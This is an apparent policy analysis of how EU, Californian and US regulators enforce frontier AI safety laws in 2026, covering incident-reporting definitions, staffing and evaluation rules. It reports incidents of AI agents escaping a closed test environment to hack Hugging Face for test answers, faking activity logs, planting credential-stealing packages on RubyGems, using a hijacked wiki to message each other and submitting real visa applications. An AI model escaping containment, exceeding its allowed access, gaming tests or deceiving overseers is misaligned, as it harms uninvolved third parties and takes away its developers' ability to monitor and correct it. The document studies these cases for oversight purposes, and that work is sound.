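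Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so the AI Office has no queue of companies to get through, and its officials can know each one individually. But a single case can occupy a whole team for months, so officials still have to choose which model to examine, which risk to ask about and which of the company's claims to check.

Frontier developers also have more power than Lipsky's clients, who usually had nowhere else to go and could do little to the official who turned them down. A developer has good lawyers, knows its models far better than any regulator, and may have a government on its side. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that the bloc would face consequences, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*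 (Soares, 2026). These advantages give officials a reason to prefer cases they can easily defend.

The AI Office also has to ration its enforcement effort. Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, before the office's powers took effect, that it was likely to begin with priorities such as safety and security. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting dangers such as biological weapons just because there had been no visible "warning shot".

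Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission's guidelines promise more trust to companies that have signed the Code of Practice, while others can expect more requests and more detailed ones. A small office needs a shortcut like this, which also rewards companies for signing. But a signature is weak evidence of safe practice. The first companies the Office is known to have pursued over safety incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed.

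### Persuade first, then escalate

Once officials have chosen a case, they have to decide how tough to be. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should start with persuasion and, if the company resists, move to warnings, then penalties, and finally drastic steps such as taking away its licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator should ease off. They drew these steps as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end at the bottom.

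The argument for starting gently and then responding in kind, a strategy game theorists call "tit for tat", is that companies have mixed motives. A regulator that punishes at the first opportunity antagonises people who were willing to comply and teaches them to hide their problems. One that only ever persuades will be exploited by companies that calculate what they can get away with. A regulator that uses tit for tat doesn't have to know in advance which sort of company it faces.

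The gentle opening depends on a credible threat later. Suppose a provider with a yearly turnover of €50 billion could save €50 million by postponing a safeguard. The EU's maximum fine for that provider is €1.5 billion, so if it cares only about money, a chance of about 3.3% of receiving that fine is enough to cancel the saving. California's maximum of $1 million for a violation wouldn't cancel it even if the fine were certain. (This leaves out damage to the company's reputation, and the possibility that the state could count many violations.)

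Intermediate penalties also matter. If a regulator's only penalty is to ban a product that millions of people use, it will rarely impose it, and the company knows that.

Persuasion also fails if officials can't tell whether it is working. In a meeting, a company that has only prepared a good presentation may sound much like one that has fixed the problem. Officials who meet the same few companies for years may also come to share their views (regulatory capture). To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups access to the regulator's information and a seat at the negotiations. The AI Office takes complaints from outsiders, but they don't sit in on its dialogues.

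### The AI Office's first four months

Dialogue is the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and the lowest level of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. The European Commission planned to continue its technical compliance dialogues after 2 August 2026 and "if anything, intensify" them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before that date as "very cooperative". Supervision could also be slow. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

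The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed them two days later in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) and posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend. According to Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. The Commission did not name them.

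Most of the recipients seem to have been asked about copyright rather than catastrophic risk. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data, or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain:

- how they protect their models, physically and digitally, from theft by people or by AI;
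- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen said the Office did not send the request to every provider because it had already been in "very close dialogue" with some of them. This is responsive regulation in practice, since companies that had talked to the Office were spared a formal demand. But a formal request can still be useful when relations are good, because Article 91 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires it to set a deadline and, unlike a friendly meeting, to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

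The Commission did not announce the deadline for the August letters. Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. In EU competition law, a company can't be fined for ignoring a "simple" request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. Euractiv reports that the August letters work similarly, in that companies have a legal duty to reply but the Commission would send a second request before fining one that didn't. The Act's article on fines doesn't mention a second request, so the extra chance looks like the Commission's choice. Christoph puts the maximum fine for withholding information at 1% of turnover, but the article on fines sets it at 3%, the same as for other breaches.

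In September the Office learned of another OpenAI incident, which outside researchers had revealed. OpenAI had filed no formal report, and a Commission spokesperson said only that the Office was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

The Commission became more insistent in October, and by the 9th it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their models (dpa-AFX 2026, *KI-Angriffe*). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient (Euronews, summarised in Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to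 monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December it was "currently assessing" their replies, and Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

| Step open to the Commission | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Since August 2025 |
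| Formal request for information | More than 30 companies in August; follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluation of a model, with compulsory access | None announced |
| Order to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model | None announced |
| Fine | None |

The Commission can also take a step between dialogue and an order by accepting a company's promises and making them legally binding. This ends the case without a finding that the company broke the law. Christoph thinks this could work well if the promises are specific, but warns that vague ones would show providers that the Office doesn't want a confrontation.

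The Commission may also lack authority over these incidents. Constantin reports that some lawyers say the Act's research exemption covers them. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". A model that breaks out of a test has reached the real world without anyone intending to test it there, so either reading is arguable. The Commission can avoid part of the dispute by asking how a provider assesses and secures the models it already sells. Asking questions is much safer for the Commission than imposing a fine, which a provider could challenge in court.

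Four months is a short time in EU enforcement. The EU's Digital Services Act began to bind the largest online platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but it fined nobody in the first year and didn't fine X until December 2025. Christoph argues that the early proceedings still mattered, because platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions. But a two-year case against a frontier developer could end long after the model has gone out of use. Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urge the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

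### After the event

California has no office whose job is to hold regular dialogues with developers, so its Attorney General usually steps in when something has visibly gone wrong. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened his investigation of OpenAI only after the Hugging Face hack. (Accounts differ on whether he did so in August or September.) In September he issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence that doesn't require a lawsuit, for more detail about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose. He said developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to make sure that their models don't carry out cyberattacks, and he expressly included attacks during testing (Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

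An attorney general's work encourages waiting for an incident before investigating. The office enforces many laws, and its lawyers move from case to case. To win, they generally have to show a court that a particular defendant broke a particular law, which is much easier after an identifiable event. They could start earlier, since they can usually issue a subpoena without first proving a violation, but without an incident or a tip they have little reason to pick one company over another. The California Attorney General's Office says it also monitors the AI industry's compliance more broadly, though SB 53 gives it no regular source of information for doing so.

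An agency with a continuing duty to supervise can ask every developer the same questions each year, compare the answers and notice when an answer changes. It may find a weakness before anyone exploits it. But much of this supervision happens in private, whereas a trial tests the evidence in public and produces a judgment that other companies can read. A lawsuit can also lead to supervision. Settlements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, often bind a company for 20 years and require regular outside assessments.

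In mid-October, as part of its own inquiry, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. A spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify.

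The FTC has no frontier AI law to enforce, so it is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, which explains its interest in marketing. A company that advertised its models as safe while knowing otherwise could face a deception case, but such a case would be harder to bring against a company that was careless and made no claims. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs the administration's AI task force, so he is helping to run a voluntary safety scheme while investigating two of the companies that signed it. That could give the voluntary promises some force, but it could also tempt the FTC to be lenient with companies that cooperate with the task force.

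### Who has the staff?

Of the bodies that receive information under frontier AI laws, the AI Office has published the most about its capacity. A Commission official told Soares that in July 2026 the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

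The two teams have 72 people in total, and enforcement is only part of their work. This autumn they had more than 30 sets of answers to read. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. On 31 July, McNeil (2026) described these in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* as an expansion already under way, but Soares reports that they still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 posts went to the two teams, the total would be 110. According to Christoph, the Swiss think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

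Neither Cal OES nor New York's new office appears to have published a headcount for its work on frontier AI, so any comparison has to rely on their powers and backgrounds.

| | AI Office (EU) | Cal OES (California) | New York's new office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 145, including 34 on compliance and 38 on AI safety | No figure for frontier AI | No figure |
| Who pays | EU budget | State budget | Large developers |
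| Nearest experience | Model evaluation and cybersecurity | Disaster response; hosts the state's cybersecurity centre | Its parent department supervises banks and insurers |
| Can demand more than the law's standard reports | Yes | SB 53 gives it no such power | Yes, by writing regulations |

New York may be in a better position than its late start suggests, because its regulator is part of the Department of Financial Services. The department routinely examines banks and has required financial companies to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours since 2017, so it has experience supervising firms that are reluctant to disclose problems. It will still have to hire people who understand frontier models. Cal OES has some relevant expertise through its cybersecurity centre, but its experts can only request, not require, more information when they find a gap in a developer's summary.

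### More inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that gives a reason for caution about limiting officials' discretion with stricter rules on whom they must inspect and how often. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which was inspecting factories but leaving many of them in violation of strict emission standards. They roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, so that officials couldn't choose which plants in the group received them.

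The plants only slightly improved their compliance, probably because inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits officials had chosen themselves. The regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violators, so a moderately dirty plant could receive an extra visit and face little more risk of a serious penalty.

Officials had been using their discretion aggressively. The researchers estimated that half of the plants would normally receive less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. They also estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. The threefold figure comes from a statistical model fitted to the experiment's data, because the experiment had no group in which the regulator chose where to make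 the same number of extra visits.

The study found that the officials had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The result doesn't rule out favouritism, since an official can generally target the worst plants and still spare one owned by a friend.

For frontier AI, this counts against a law that would make a small team divide its time evenly among all companies and risks. But the Gujarat officials had many plants to choose from and past visits to guide them. The AI Office has only a few leading developers to oversee, so it could examine all of them regularly and use its discretion to decide what to look at in each. It is also likely to have the poorest information about risks that have not yet caused an incident, such as biological weapons. Some routine or random checks for those risks would therefore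 be worthwhile, even if most found nothing.

Officials can keep their freedom to choose targets and still account for how they use it. The AI Office could publish how many requests it sent, how many companies answered late and how often it escalated, without naming anyone. Outsiders could then see whether dialogue was leading to changes.

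## Which incidents get reported?

Officials can use their discretion only on incidents they know about, and they mostly rely on developers to tell them. The best test of that arrangement so far is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had hacked its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, so it had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an environment without internet access. They reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

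Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, KQED reported. The break-in injured nobody and appears to have done limited financial damage, but a company's experimental software had attacked a business that had nothing to do with the experiment. SB 53 had applied for more than six months by then, yet *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report the attack to California.

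### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term identically. It covers:

- the theft of a frontier model's weights, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning death or serious injury for more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
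- a model's deception of its own developer, under certain conditions.

Only the deception category can apply before someone has suffered harm. If a foreign state stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer might have nothing to report under these laws until somebody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena object that a report on a disaster that kills many people will add little, because the government will already know about it. This is slightly overstated, since the developer may be the only one who knows that its model contributed to a death, but a report at that stage would come too late to prevent the death.

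### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

Since nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had to report it only if it met the conditions for deception. These require the model to have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

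OpenAI's models got past its controls, but a model can do that without deceiving anyone, by using whatever means it finds to finish its task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't clear from public reports whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking a log is about as clear an example of deception as a model is likely to provide, unless a court requires proof of intent.

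The exclusion for evaluations is sensible, because a company that tests whether its model will lie shouldn't have to report every lie. KQED understood the exclusion to cover OpenAI's test, but it applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit "this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, and apparently didn't expect the models to attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the exclusion probably doesn't apply, and their reading fits the wording better than KQED's. OpenAI could reply that anyone who asks a model to defeat security controls, with its safety filters off, is trying to elicit roughly what happened.

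Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. The case for reporting is that SB 53 expressly lists cyberattacks committed by a model without meaningful human oversight as one way a catastrophe could happen, and the models had just committed a small one. Arnold and Llerena counter that the break-in fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage, and that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the risk somewhat. The definition also gives no baseline for "increased". If the comparison is with what OpenAI believed before the test, the case for reporting is fairly strong, because the company had evidently expected its closed environment to contain the models.

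A company has to report an incident only if every condition is met. Suppose its lawyer thinks there is a 70% chance that a court would find deception, a 70% chance that it would reject the evaluation defence, and a 70% chance that it would find increased risk. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that the company had to report is only about 34%, even though the lawyer expects to lose on each point.

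SB 53's reporting requirement also may not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that was mainly responsible. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, but doesn't require it. LawAI notes that public information doesn't settle whether OpenAI trained this model with more than that.

### The state's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable.

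The general point is right, since the state doesn't need a report on catastrophic risk when a criminal steals an employee's password at an AI company. But in the Hugging Face incident, the AI company's models were the attackers. The spokesperson's reason explains why SB 53 has a threshold but not why this incident fell below it, and neither remark identifies the condition that Cal OES thought was missing. Snow also spoke about two weeks before the METR and Redwood investigation appeared, so the strongest public evidence of deception wasn't available to him.

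Cal OES can't bind the Attorney General or a court, but its reading will probably matter a good deal, because a developer deciding whether to report a similar incident can now cite the agency that would have received the report.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, complained that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that when the law passed, it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met its thresholds for reporting. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the hack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and further measures against loss of control. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's act, called the veto a mistake.

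Wiener may be right, but SB 1047 never took effect, so no agency had the chance to read it narrowly. Newsom's office answered the critics by saying SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

### Knowing too much before reporting

Arnold and Llerena's most important objection is that the deception category is circular. The state wants reports because developers know far more than it does about what their models can do and how they fail. But a developer has to report only after it has determined that its model deceived it and that catastrophic risk has increased, which may take a long investigation. Until then, it can keep its suspicions to itself.

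The reporting form has the same problem. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report to include the date, a "short and plain" description, whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. A developer that can't yet give those reasons has a plausible excuse for waiting. After reporting, it may send more information but doesn't have to.

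After the Hugging Face hack, evidence about the first condition emerged only because OpenAI let outsiders investigate. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded, but they still found the faked logs. If OpenAI had refused them access, the argument that it didn't need to report would look stronger.

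SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have tried to file a report. But a victim would have difficulty knowing whether a model deceived the company that built it. Cal OES must also review reports from developers, but can choose whether to review those from the public.

A company that assesses its risks less thoroughly has less to disclose, because the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send Cal OES cover only the assessments they choose to carry out. LawAI recommends requiring reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and replacing the deception test with events that a developer can observe, such as a model getting round its developer's controls, a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously, or unauthorised access to unreleased weights. Developers would have to report these events whether or not anyone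 was harmed. That definition would have left OpenAI little room for argument in July.

Cal OES could reasonably worry about receiving too many reports. METR had found months earlier that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and some of that cheating might count as getting around a control. If developers had to report each case separately, officials could miss the important ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic, combined reports for less urgent events, and a brief notice during an emergency, followed by a fuller account. That seems a better way to limit the burden than asking developers to settle the legal question first.

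California has started to move in this direction. On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which told officials to consider how the Legislature could extend the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The request suggests that the existing definition does not clearly cover these incidents. Two months later, the state recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In early December, Newsom was planning another order to help agencies carry out new AI rules faster, according to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (2026). The Legislature would still have to change the definition.

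### Serious incidents in Europe

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the EU's AI Office. Euractiv covered the notification, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also treats it as established. The EU imposes a broader reporting duty, though the wording of the AI Act alone might not have required this report.

The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning products set up for particular uses, before they added the chapter on general-purpose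 models. They didn't adapt it when they extended the reporting duty to those models.

Bastians and Herbosch think that only harm to property could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face hack. But "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the hack didn't damage any. On a literal reading, OpenAI might have had nothing to report to the EU either.

The European Commission closed much of this gap with guidance. Its guidelines count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model" as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also requires a company to report when its model's involvement leads, even indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these duties, so a provider that ignores its interpretation takes a risk.

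| | Critical safety incident (California, New York, Illinois) | Serious incident (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| One death | Only if it results from stolen weights or loss of control | Yes, if the incident led to it directly or indirectly |
| Damage to property | Only above $1 billion, from a catastrophic risk | "Serious harm" |
| Cyberattack by a model that harms nobody physically | Only if the conditions for deception are met | Yes, if "serious", under the Commission's guidelines and the Code |
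| Theft of weights that harms nobody physically | No | Yes, if "serious", under the guidelines and the Code |

The word "related" leaves some doubt about whether the guidelines cover attacks *by* a model or only attacks *on* one. Bastians and Herbosch favour the broader reading because the Commission's examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. They also point out that the Code treats cyber offences by a model as a risk that providers must address.

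The Act's research exemption may still have exempted the hack from the reporting rules, and Küsters considers this likely in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. But one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been released publicly on 9 July, which gave OpenAI more reason to report the hack than if all the models had been unreleased.

### RubyGems and the German wiki

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face hack became public, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages. Some of these tried to steal users' credentials, according to Bastians and Herbosch. OpenAI had not formally reported the incident, which outside researchers revealed in September.

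OpenAI's description of the event suggests a reason. The company said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI believed this, it could have concluded that no serious breach had occurred. Euractiv inferred that the company might be reading the reporting duty narrowly, since it had reported only what seemed to be its most serious known incident. Bastians and Herbosch also think the duty's uncertain scope may partly explain the silence.

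Both explanations are guesses about OpenAI's motives. The researchers and the company give different accounts of the facts that matter most legally, and the company decides which account to rely on when it considers whether to report. A failed attempt to steal credentials may not be a "breach". Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to say whether near misses count, and think a near miss should count if it reveals a material increase in systemic risk.

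Although OpenAI had a duty to report throughout this period, the Commission could not fine it for a breach until August. That may have made it easier in May to leave a doubtful incident unreported, but it doesn't explain why the company still hadn't filed a report in mid-September.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident to the Commission. Researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to exchange messages, in roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, said that OpenAI had reported it. Euractiv later wrote that it had not. The confusion may come from Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who said while commenting on the wiki on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Brussels Times'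 *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) didn't record him saying which incident the report concerned, and he may have meant the report on Hugging Face. Euractiv's version is more likely to be right because it is later and distinguishes between the incidents.

The wiki incident is harder to classify under the Commission's definition than the Hugging Face one. According to The Next Web, the agents stole nothing and nobody had demonstrated any measurable harm. The Code requires cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days, but it sets no obvious deadline for reporting alarming model behavior that causes no such harm.

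The Commission has said more about what a report should contain than about when a company must send one. Regnier warned that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that there was no report on RubyGems, but the article quoted no judgement on whether OpenAI should have filed one. The resulting inquiries may settle the question. Until then, other providers can see that OpenAI did not report at least one incident and has not been fined for it.

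Even with better definitions, a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Outside researchers exposed the RubyGems and wiki incidents, and Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion into its systems. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and rules on which data developers must keep. Someone who finds an agent misbehaving could then identify the company responsible, and the company would have the records to investigate.

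### Reports that no law clearly requires

Developers have disclosed several incidents voluntarily. In October, Anthropic revealed that a model had been practising on a copy of a US government form when the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic told the government about the incident on its own initiative.

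According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's AI task force responded that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for doing so. No statute requires these reports. The task force may have enough influence over the companies to get them anyway, but, like California, it will have to decide what counts as an incident. The visa applications, for example, did almost no damage but were still worth knowing about.

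OpenAI announced its own framework in September for disclosing misaligned behaviour faster. Such promises help, but Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. In July, KQED could name only two developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta has since disclosed one too. Nobody outside the other companies can tell whether they have had fewer incidents or merely said less about them. Bastians and Herbosch suggest protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do.

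### Late trials and missing injuries

Organisations may often report late or not at all when the authorities rarely penalise them, as happened under an older US law. It requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of completing the trial. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked the 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of them (41%), and for 64% including late reports. The Food and Drug Administration could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined any.

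Compliance hadn't improved since the middle of 2018. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors outside the US government. Sponsors that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few, presumably because they had staff and routines for complying. Large AI developers can afford both, so there is some reason to hope they will do better than 41%.

In other ways, trial results should be much easier to police than AI incidents. The sponsor registers the trial and its completion date, so anyone can work out which results are missing, as DeVito and his colleagues did. Missing reports of AI incidents can't be found this way, because nobody keeps a public list of, for example, the times a model has escaped from a test.

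Workplace injuries are closer to AI incidents in that the employer often learns of an injury first and decides whether to record it. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, compared employers' reports in Michigan with workers' compensation claims and other records. The national survey, which relies on employers, missed 61% of the cases, or as much as 68% when the researchers included an estimate of cases missing from all the records.

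The gaps may also be larger at companies that are less careful about safety. In *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) studied 38 construction companies. Those whose workers described a poor safety climate had left 81% of eligible injuries out of their official logs, compared with 47% at companies with a good safety climate. The sample is small and covers only one industry, but it suggests that comparing companies by the number of incidents they report could make the careless ones look safest.

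From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Under the agency's interpretation of SB 53, the summary does not have to include the Hugging Face hack.

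## What happens to required safety evaluations?

An evaluation should reveal a danger before a company releases a model or comes to depend on it, whereas an incident report describes a danger that has already appeared. The EU's Code of Practice sets out in some detail how a provider should test its most advanced models, while California's SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise any assessments its own safety framework calls for. Under both, the company that built the model designs the test and is the first to interpret the result.

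### What the rules require

The Code's duties, as printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, centre on a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. It must cover at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Other researchers should be able to reproduce the tests. Testers must also try hard to bring out everything the model can do (known as elicitation) and be at least as good at this as the people likely to misuse the model.

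Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is when the provider searched early and found nobody qualified, in which case it must treat the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty. The second is when the model is about as safe as an earlier "reference" model, or safer. The reference model may never have gone through the Code's assessment, because a provider can use any model released before the Code was published in July 2025, as long as it knows enough about that model and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

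The provider then sends the AI Office a Model Report. It contains the relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the provider's reasons for finding the risk acceptable. The samples let specialists check whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a fault in the test. If the AI Office thinks a provider is acting in good faith, the provider can release the model with an interim report and send the test results up to 15 business days later.

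SB 53 requires much less. A large developer must summarise its assessments and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If the developer's framework promises no outside testing, it can lawfully report that no third-party evaluators were involved.

### The words left to judgement

Much of the strictness of these duties depends on a few words.

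| Term | Rule | What the text says about it |
|---|---|---|
| "State-of-the-art" evaluation | EU Code | Must go beyond "best practice", meaning what providers accept as best |
| "Appropriate" method | EU Code | Suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk |
| "Acceptable" risk | EU Code | The provider sets the criteria and justifies them |
| "Materially undermined" safety justification | EU Code | Gives examples, such as new tools or a serious incident |
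| "Extensively" used inside the company | SB 53 | No definition |
| "Substantially modified" model | SB 53 | The developer explains in its framework how it decides |

The company interprets all of these first. In Europe, the AI Office can then dispute its reading, and a court may make the final decision if the company challenges a fine. In California, the Attorney General would have to sue before a judge considered the question. The Code's instruction to interpret its measures in light of their purpose gives the AI Office some support, because a company that ran a technically correct but useless test would have a weak defence.

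The definition of "best practice" is a concern because it depends on what providers accept. If they all tested too little, the standard would fall, although "state of the art" also includes research done by others.

Outsiders can also influence these interpretations. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* proposes how much detail a provider should give about its model's intended behaviour. For example, a provider that forbids its model to help make bombs should say whether the model may still give general information about them. The proposal isn't binding, but an understaffed regulator may well welcome criteria that are already written.

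### How a test can comply and still be weak

Developers make many versions of the same model, and the choice of which one to test can decide the result of a safety evaluation. The public version usually refuses dangerous requests, so testing it mostly measures how well the refusals work. A "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with any request, better shows what a person could do after getting around the safeguards. Under the Code, testers should have the version with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate" and if such a version exists.

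Testers have even more choice in how they elicit a model's capabilities. They can give it better tools, more computing time, extra training or more attempts at each task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares testing at eight companies. It records results on some weapons-related tests under a "pass@5" rule, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

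In a hypothetical example, a company tests a model on 100 hacking tasks and will treat it as dangerous if it solves at least half. The model has a 40% chance of solving each of 60 tasks on any one attempt, and can't solve the other 40 at all. With one attempt per task, it should solve about 24 and be treated as safe. With five independent attempts, its chance of solving each of the 60 at least once rises to 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, so it should solve about 55 and be treated as dangerous.

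Both choices are defensible, because an attacker may get only one try if the first failure alerts the victim, but hundreds if they can practise on a copy of the victim's software. The Code's duty to match the abilities of likely attackers favours five attempts or more, since someone planning a serious attack would probably practise. Either number would comply with SB 53 if the company's framework allowed it. If the company had set the threshold at 65 tasks, the model would not have exceeded it however many attempts it was given.

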